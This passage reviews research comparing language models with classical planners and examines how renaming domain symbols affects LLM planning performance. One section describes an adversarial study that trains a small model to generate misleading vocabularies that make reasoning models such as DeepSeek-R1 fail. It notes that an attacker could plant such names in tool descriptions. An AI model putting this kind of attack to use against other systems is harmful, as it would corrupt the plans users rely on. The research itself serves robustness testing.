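For at least 105 of the 360 tasks, only one of GPT-5 and LAMA solved the task. GPT-5's total depended on its results in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122.

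Spanner is hard for LAMA mainly because of how LAMA estimates its progress, not because the task is difficult. Each spanner works only once, and the path to the gate runs one way, so an agent that walks past a spanner can't come back for it. LAMA's estimate partly ignores delete effects, so a used spanner seems to stay usable and one seems enough for all the nuts. This gives the search little guidance to pick up the rest. A language model can solve the task from the rules by planning to take every spanner on the way. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks. LAMA probably solved only the smallest ones, since its longest plan had 21 actions.

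Childsnack has a similar problem. A cook who uses gluten-free bread for children without allergies may run out before the children with allergies have eaten. Making the gluten-free sandwiches first avoids this, but a planner without this rule can spend its 30 minutes trying sandwiches in different orders.

No such recipe exists for Sokoban. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and checking whether a push is safe may require looking many moves ahead. In Rovers, the rovers have different equipment and can take different routes, and a model has to keep track of these differences over hundreds of actions. LAMA found plans for 34 of the Rovers tasks and GPT-5 for 14.

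The models therefore seem strongest where a short general method solves tasks of any size, and weakest where a solver has to search or do a lot of bookkeeping. This interpretation is based on eight domains, and Miconic doesn't fit it well. Its elevator can fetch and deliver one passenger at a time, yet GPT-5 failed 10 of the 45 tasks, perhaps because the plans get so long.

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found in *SokoBench* that reasoning models got steadily worse at simplified Sokoban puzzles when the solution took more than 25 moves, and suggested that there is a fundamental limit on how far ahead the models can plan. The 500-action plans show that 25 moves can't be a general limit on planning, though it may be a limit for puzzles where the model has to track positions on a grid. Giving the models tools to parse, check and solve PDDL problems helped only modestly. A planner should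 solve such puzzles easily, so the models probably often described them incorrectly.

### Recognizing a renamed domain

Corrêa and colleagues found that even when every name was a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains in its reasoning, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. Blocksworld is fairly easy to recognize because its four actions form two pairs of opposites, and all four change the one fact that involves no objects (the hand is empty).

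Once a model recognizes Blocksworld behind the random strings, it can apply the method it learned in training and write the answer in the new names. In 2024 GPT-4 could rarely do this even with a dictionary in the prompt. A high score on these four domains could therefore reflect recall of a method, but not of a plan, because no stored plan fits a newly generated task with hundreds of blocks. The model still has to carry out the method without error.

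The other four domains are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified them, yet its score there fell by only a few tasks. If its success had depended on identifying the domain, the score should have fallen much further. This is good evidence that the model can use rules it has just read.

It isn't proof, for two reasons. A model may draw on familiar material without naming it, and the maze experiments at Arizona State showed that reasoning text can be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. A small overall loss can also conceal large changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks with random strings, but this was the sum of 23 more in some domains and 32 fewer in others:

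| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 21 | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 38 | 25 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 6 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 23 | 9 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 6 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 9 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 39 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 22 | 27 | 27 | 21 |

It is strange that meaningless names would help with Blocksworld and Spanner. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and the extra reasoning may have prevented some mistakes. Chance may also have played a part, since the model attempted each task only once.

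DeepSeek-R1 lost the most overall, but its losses varied by domain. It kept 34 of its 38 Spanner tasks and 28 of its 33 Childsnack tasks, but only 3 of its 19 in Blocksworld, the best known of the eight domains. Apparently it could work out the simple methods for Spanner and Childsnack from the rules, while its skill at Blocksworld depended on the usual words.

Domains invented after a model's training would be a cleaner test because the model could not recognize them. Silver and colleagues did this in 2023 with their domain Heavy.

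### Cost, correctness and optimal plans

The planners need far fewer resources to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, more than 100 times the memory available to LAMA. The difference in money is smaller. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100 and the R1 experiments about $9. If these sums cover both versions of all 360 tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per task. The Arizona State group had paid 42 cents per problem for o1-preview, mostly on much smaller problems.

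Unlike LAMA, a language model doesn't guarantee a correct plan, and GPT-5's answers were wrong or missing for 43% of the tasks. VAL can reject the wrong plans, but then the user has no plan. A model's failure to find a plan also doesn't mean that none exists, whereas some planners can prove that there is none by searching every reachable state.

The test also didn't require optimal plans, which helps the models. A model can put every block on the table first and still get full credit, however many moves this wastes. So the results show that language models rival planners at finding a valid plan, which is only one of the things planners do.

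To guarantee optimal plans, planners use a heuristic, a function *h*(*s*) that estimates the cost of getting from state *s* to the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. In Blocksworld, for example, a planner can count the goal facts of the form "x is on y" that aren't true yet. Each action makes at most one such fact true, so the count is never too high.

The search method A* always continues with the partial plan for which

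*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

is lowest, where *g*(*s*) is the cost so far. When it selects a complete plan of cost *C*, every unfinished alternative has an *f* of at least *C*. Since *h* never overestimates, none of them can lead to a cheaper plan.

*LeanPlan* (2026) uses a language model to write a search heuristic and a proof that the heuristic is admissible. A computer then checks the proof, so the plans are guaranteed to be optimal without anyone having to trust the model. The search finds the plans, not the model.

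### Newer models and everyday constraints

Several benchmarks from 2026 test models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on quite different problems. Most return to everyday tasks such as planning trips and work schedules, now with definite requirements that can be checked.

| Benchmark | How the model gets its information | Best model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanningBench | All in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 63.2% |
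| DeepPlanning | Partly through tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.9% |
| SCHEDBench | All in the prompt | GPT-5.5 | 55.9% |
| MindTopo, planning tasks | From pictures, one step at a time | GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% |
| TREK | Partly through tools, with some needs unstated | GPT-5.6 | 46.2% |

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench* (a different benchmark from PlanBench), tested models on 467 problems of more than 30 types, including hiring plans, student groupings and power dispatch. Each problem has a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4 met 92.4% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63.2% of the problems. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 88.4% and 53.3%. Gaps of this size are unsurprising, since a model that made independent errors at GPT-5.4's rate would miss at least one requirement in about 38% of problems with six requirements.

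Wrong calculations or assignments made up 61% to 84% of the errors on PlanningBench, depending on the model. Models left out a requirement much less often. They usually took in the rules but combined them incorrectly. Where possible, the problems have a single best solution, so a workable plan may not be enough. The benchmark's main weakness is that another language model judges the answers, which brings back some of the uncertainty that validators had removed.

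The same problems can also be used to train models. Reinforcement learning on 300 of them raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate benchmark, from 28.9% to 46.9%.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) also uses a program to judge the models' answers. Its 1,132 problems come from standard collections for factory, project, timetable and nurse scheduling. The zero-shot prompt states the rules and tells the model to return only the finished schedule. GPT-5.5 produced a schedule that broke no hard rule for 55.9% of the problems, compared with 29.5% for the next best model and 3.7% for GPT-5.4. Sharma and Sharma generally used the models' default settings. GPT-5.4 may have done little or no reasoning at its default, since it led PlanningBench with its reasoning effort at the maximum.

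GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for nearly all the job-shop problems, where jobs have to pass through machines in a fixed order, but for only 4% of the hardest project-scheduling problems. Running one operation at a time always gives a feasible job-shop schedule, so the job-shop result doesn't show that the schedules were good. The models also did worse when the researchers reworded a problem without changing its meaning, which would not affect a scheduling program. Changing the order of the constraints had the clearest effect.

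Travel planning comes closest to the household tasks of 2022. In TREK, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 533 solvable trips to plan, with tools for looking up flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in an invented but consistent database. A program scores each plan on up to nine criteria. GPT-5.6 met every applicable criterion for 46.2% of the trips, and the median across the models was 6.6%.

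GPT-5.6 had trouble mainly with one criterion, the traveller's unstated needs. It satisfied these in 46.3% of the cases where they applied, but met each of the other criteria at least 86.7% of the time. The program checks the needs against a fixed table, which the model never sees, listing the facilities that, say, an elderly traveller or a family with children requires. A low score may therefore mean that the model didn't consider the traveller, or only that it had a different idea of what the traveller would want. As with the older common-sense benchmarks, part of the answer depends on knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. Qi and colleagues point out that every task has a reference plan with a perfect score, but someone without the table might not be able to find it.

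The clearest sign of progress since Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from puzzles. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in five small environments, where the model sees a picture, chooses an action, and gets a new picture. In one, it rotates pieces of pipe until they all connect to the source. In another, it moves coloured blocks through a single empty slot until they are in the right order.

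| Model | Pipes | Block order | All five environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 40.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Random legal actions | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for most of the tasks in the competition domains but solved only 3 of 300 block-order puzzles. It may have misread the pictures, because it correctly answered only 19% of the benchmark's questions about what the pictures show or how a change would affect them. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 60% of those questions, so part of its lead in planning probably comes from better vision.

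Ge and colleagues also tried planning with models that generate video. Some of the 1,890 videos they evaluated ended with the puzzle solved and would have passed a check of the last frame alone, but none reached the solution using only valid steps.

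## 2026: how much the meaning of words still matters

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of the competition tasks, down from 68%. Other studies from 2026 also changed only the words of a problem, and some of the models they tested dropped far more. The size of the drop depended on the model, the task and, to a surprising degree, which words the researchers chose.

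### Renaming a few symbols at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. Each time they replaced a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The prompt stated the full rules in PDDL without a worked example, and a program ran every plan.

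| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 (37.5%) |
| All | 16 (40%) |

Blocksworld has only nine such names, so replacing a quarter of them changes about two. Qwen then solved only two fewer problems, perhaps because it could work out the replaced names from the rest. The drop from 27 to 16 is unlikely to be due to chance, but 40 problems are too few to show the exact shape of the decline. Qwen never declined to answer, but its plans contained more malformed and impossible actions.

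Another result in the same paper conflicts with the graded test. On two separate sets of 40 problems, Qwen solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with all names replaced. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain this. The graded test is the better measure of how much names matter, because it uses the same problems throughout. But Qwen's score with ordinary names was less than half as high here as in the graded test, so the size of the effect may also depend heavily on the sample.

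### Which names do the most harm

In general game playing, a program receives a game's rules in a formal language and has to play it without further preparation. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests how well models follow rules in 35 such games, including chess, checkers and Connect Four. In the part of the study with changed names, the prompt gave the rules and five moves, and the model had to write out the exact resulting state. The model didn't have to choose any moves, so this part tests prediction rather than planning.

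The researchers replaced the names in three ways: with numbered placeholders ("term12" for a cell of the board), with dictionary words ("openvessel") and with random strings of five to eight characters ("AoinIj6"). These are the shares of states that each model got exactly right:

| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
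| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the losses mild, which is fair for the Gemini models if partly correct states get credit. But GPT-OSS lost most of its score on every measure they used.

They explain the order by saying that dictionary words have everyday meanings that conflict with the rules. Placeholders have no such meanings but look alike, so a model can easily confuse "term12" with "term21". Random strings avoid both problems. The evidence about dictionary words is fairly good, since they gave the lowest exact scores for all four models. The advantage of random strings over placeholders is less certain, because the results for the two Gemini models conflict and GPT-OSS scored about the same with both. Counting how often a model wrote one placeholder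 where another belonged would have directly tested whether models confuse them.

Familiar names can also cause mistakes. In one farming and trading game, the written rules don't say that players lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow a different kind, though common sense would add this. The Gemini models applied the missing rule anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission, so it had the information it needed to follow the rules as written.

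For planning itself, the widest comparison of names comes from Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 300 Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks. QwQ solved 96% of them with ordinary names. The researchers then tried 20 other sets of names, including the misleading words from PlanBench. Here are nine of them:

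| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |
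| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |

PlanBench uses the set with "attack", on which QwQ scored 33%. If PlanBench had used the gardening words in 2023 instead, QwQ would have scored 5%, and with "whisper" and "banish" it would have scored 48%. A Mystery Blocksworld score therefore measures performance with one vocabulary, and it may be a poor guide to how a model copes with unfamiliar names in general.

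Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words hurt performance most when they are related to each other, because the model then has more trouble ignoring their usual meanings. This fits the results for the gardening and courtroom words, but the cooking words are also related, and QwQ did about as well with them as with invented words. A mismatch in meaning can't be the whole explanation either, because "connect" and "disconnect" are close in meaning to "stack" and "unstack", yet that set tied for the lowest score.

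When the names were random strings, QwQ recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld, and its reasoning took about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that its training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld. QwQ still scored 31 points lower than it did with ordinary names.

Random strings were the least harmful names in both studies, at least for the strongest model in the games. But GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 had all done worse with random strings than with misleading words. String length may partly explain the difference, since GPT-4 had to copy names of 16 characters, while QwQ's names had only six.

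### Names chosen to mislead

Unlike these researchers, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) optimized their names to make models fail. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, they trained a small language model to propose complete sets of names, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek tried to solve a problem written with each set. Training made the small model more likely to propose sets like those that had caused failures, with a bonus for names far from the originals in meaning. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

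The main targets were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and the researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B. The tasks were Blocksworld with at most five blocks and two easy tasks on a small grid: fetching a key to unlock a door, and going to a particular object. These are the success rates with the rules in the prompt and no worked example:

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the untrained model | Names from the trained model |
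|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Object, R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Blocksworld, Qwen3-Next | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| Blocksworld, GPT-OSS | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

Obadinma and Zhu report that their trained names reduced success by over 70%. For R1 this is true of the two grid tasks, but on Blocksworld the drop was 63%. Training the names also made less difference on Blocksworld than the 70% figure implies, since random English words alone lowered o4-mini's success rate to 44% and the trained names lowered it only to 40%. Training made more difference on the door task, where random words lowered R1's success rate by just 10 points and the trained names lowered it by 69.

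Some of the failures may be extraction errors rather than mistakes by the target models. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, extracted the actions from each answer before a program checked them. If it miscopied one of the strange names, the plan counted as wrong.

An average over random names estimates how well a model will plan with unfamiliar vocabulary. The trained names test the stronger claim that names make no difference. A planning program performs the same whatever the names are, so its worst case equals its average. R1's 14% on the door task shows that names do affect R1, which an average of 73% would have largely hidden. The result doesn't show how common such vocabularies are, and a longer search might find worse ones. This sensitivity to names matters most where an attacker could control them, for example by editing the tool descriptions a model reads before planning.

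Misleading names seem to have made R1 unreliable at planning without removing the ability. When the researchers told it that a plan had failed and allowed up to three attempts, its success on Blocksworld with the trained names rose from 33% to 76%. At least one of three independent attempts at 33% each would succeed about 70% of the time, so much of the improvement could come from trying again.

In one of R1's printed failures, four blocks stand in a tower. Their names are long compounds, two of which begin with "improvisational", as does the name for being on the table. R1's plan starts by taking one block off another that it isn't on. In its reasoning, R1 checked this action against the initial state and found it impossible, but after more confusion about the names, it gave the same plan as its answer.

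### What the models could translate

Obadinma and Zhu then asked the models to guess the ordinary meaning of each misleading name from the task description. They rewrote the tasks with these guesses and tested the models again. On the task of going to an object, 82% of o4-mini's guesses matched the original meanings, as judged by another model, and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. The researchers concluded that the models understand a renamed domain but fail to use this understanding when they plan.

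The Blocksworld results support this less well. R1's success rose from 33% to 55%, still far below the 89% it reached with the original names. The judge counted 53% of R1's guesses as correct, but it had also counted 30% of the misleading names as matches before any translation. R1 therefore recovered much less of the vocabulary than o4-mini did on the easier task.

In 2024, GPT-4 gained little from a ready-made dictionary, but it had to answer in the misleading words. The models in this experiment translated in a separate step and could then read and answer in ordinary words.

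### Inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, which each layer updates. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ's vectors for the action names at many points in its reasoning. They subtracted the average over all four actions from each vector, which left the part specific to one action. If QwQ comes to treat "attack" in one vocabulary and "illuminate" in another as the same action, picking up a block, the two vectors should become more alike.

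The similarity did rise until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning and then levelled off, about when QwQ usually moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. The vectors for different actions moved apart. Even with ordinary names, the vectors came to resemble those the renamed versions shared, so the process doesn't only compensate for strange words.

The model Alibaba trained QwQ from showed nearly the same change when given QwQ's reasoning, though a little more slowly. Training for reasoning therefore seems to produce a model that writes enough text for the adaptation to happen, rather than creating the adaptation itself.

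The growing similarity doesn't prove that QwQ uses these vectors to plan. After thousands of tokens about the same kind of puzzle, the sentences around "attack" and "illuminate" are alike too, which could make the vectors similar by itself. The researchers therefore altered the vectors while QwQ was working. They took a vector *v* for each action and each kind of fact from a late stage of successful solutions and mixed it into the current vector *h* at an early stage:

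*h′* = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*.

They then rescaled *h′* to the length of *h*. If the late vectors contain information QwQ has computed about the puzzle, giving the model these vectors early should help.

It helped slightly. At layer 20, average accuracy over 14 vocabularies rose by 1.6 percentage points with vectors from the same vocabulary and by 1.8 points with vectors averaged over all 14. Random vectors at that layer lowered it by 0.4 points. In the published analysis, the gains were barely statistically significant at two of the four layers, without a correction for testing several layers. The paper also reports a rise from 33% to 43%, but only for the PlanBench words at whichever layer worked best.

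In another experiment, accuracy fell 2.9 points further when the researchers subtracted the vectors that QwQ had developed than when they subtracted vectors belonging to the wrong actions. These effects may be small because each intervention covered only 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of a much longer chain of thought. But QwQ also stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers temporarily replaced the vectors of all the actions with a single one, so it can evidently recover the differences between the actions from the rest of the text.

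Random vectors did help in the first ten layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the vectors disrupted the words' usual meanings, which had been interfering. This fits the low scores for vocabularies with a strong theme of their own.

### Why the losses differ

Across the results, the same kind of change can look trivial or devastating. The column for unrelated words excludes the names that Obadinma and Zhu trained a model to find, and QwQ's figure in that column is an average over 14 vocabularies.

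| Model | Task | Ordinary names | Random strings or tokens | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Competition domains | 68% | 64% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Game states after five moves | 73% | 64% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Blocksworld, up to five blocks | 89% | – | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Blocksworld, up to five blocks | 93% | – | 21% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Unlocking a door | 83% | – | 80% |
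| QwQ-32B | Blocksworld, four blocks | 96% | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Blocksworld, mostly two or three blocks | 67.5% | 40% | – |

Stronger models generally lose less performance when the ordinary names are replaced, but a model that scores high with ordinary names can still do much worse without them. GPT-OSS did slightly better than R1 on ordinary Blocksworld but much worse when random English words replaced the names.

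The length of the reasoning also seems to matter. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested three models built from Qwen 2.5 32B. On the PlanBench words, the ordinary version averaged about 1,500 tokens and solved no puzzles. A version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers averaged 8,500 tokens and solved 8%, and QwQ averaged 16,200 and solved 35%. The models also differ in training, so length may not be the cause. But if a model has to work out what the names mean before it can plan, it needs enough tokens to do so. QwQ had a limit of 24,576 tokens and probably ran out on some puzzles.

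Replacing names with random English words lowered GPT-OSS's score by 72 points on Blocksworld but only 3 on the door task. In Blocksworld, the blocks were renamed too, while the door task kept the original names for grid positions and directions, so the task was still recognizable as moving around a map.

Problem size explains how Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model without long reasoning, solved 40% of its problems with every name replaced. Debnath and colleagues took their 40 problems from a pool of 126, of which 80 had only two or three blocks. Renaming lowers performance more on longer tasks. In the games, placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact states by 9 points after one move and by 18 points after ten.

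### Poor reading or dependence on language

These losses could mean that models can plan but read unfamiliar symbols poorly. They could also mean that planning depends on familiar language, so a model that understood every rule would still fail to find a plan without the usual words.

Poor reading must be part of the answer, because names mattered in the games, which required no planning. A model that loses track of which symbol is which will write bad plans however well it can search. The translation experiment also seems to support this explanation, but it can't separate poor reading from poor planning, because translating a problem makes it readable and also brings back the familiar language that planning might depend on.

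A better test would be to ask a model individual questions about a renamed problem, such as whether an action is possible, and then ask it for a plan. Correct answers followed by bad plans would suggest that the planning depends on the words. R1's printed failure is one such case, since its output correctly identified the first action as impossible but kept it in the plan. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

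The evidence suggests that the strongest models don't depend heavily on familiar words, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few tasks even in domains it never identified. But random strings appear to be among the easier replacements. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test their misleading names on a model that strong, so Gemini's worst-case score could still be much lower than its average.

A model that makes mistakes with misleading names may still be able to plan, since people have trouble with such names too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), a paper on program code with disguised names, treats confidently misreading misleading names as a known human failure. It also cites earlier work in which such code made people switch from quick, intuitive reasoning to slow, deliberate reasoning. R1 and QwQ likewise reasoned at much greater length on Blocksworld with most of the new vocabularies.
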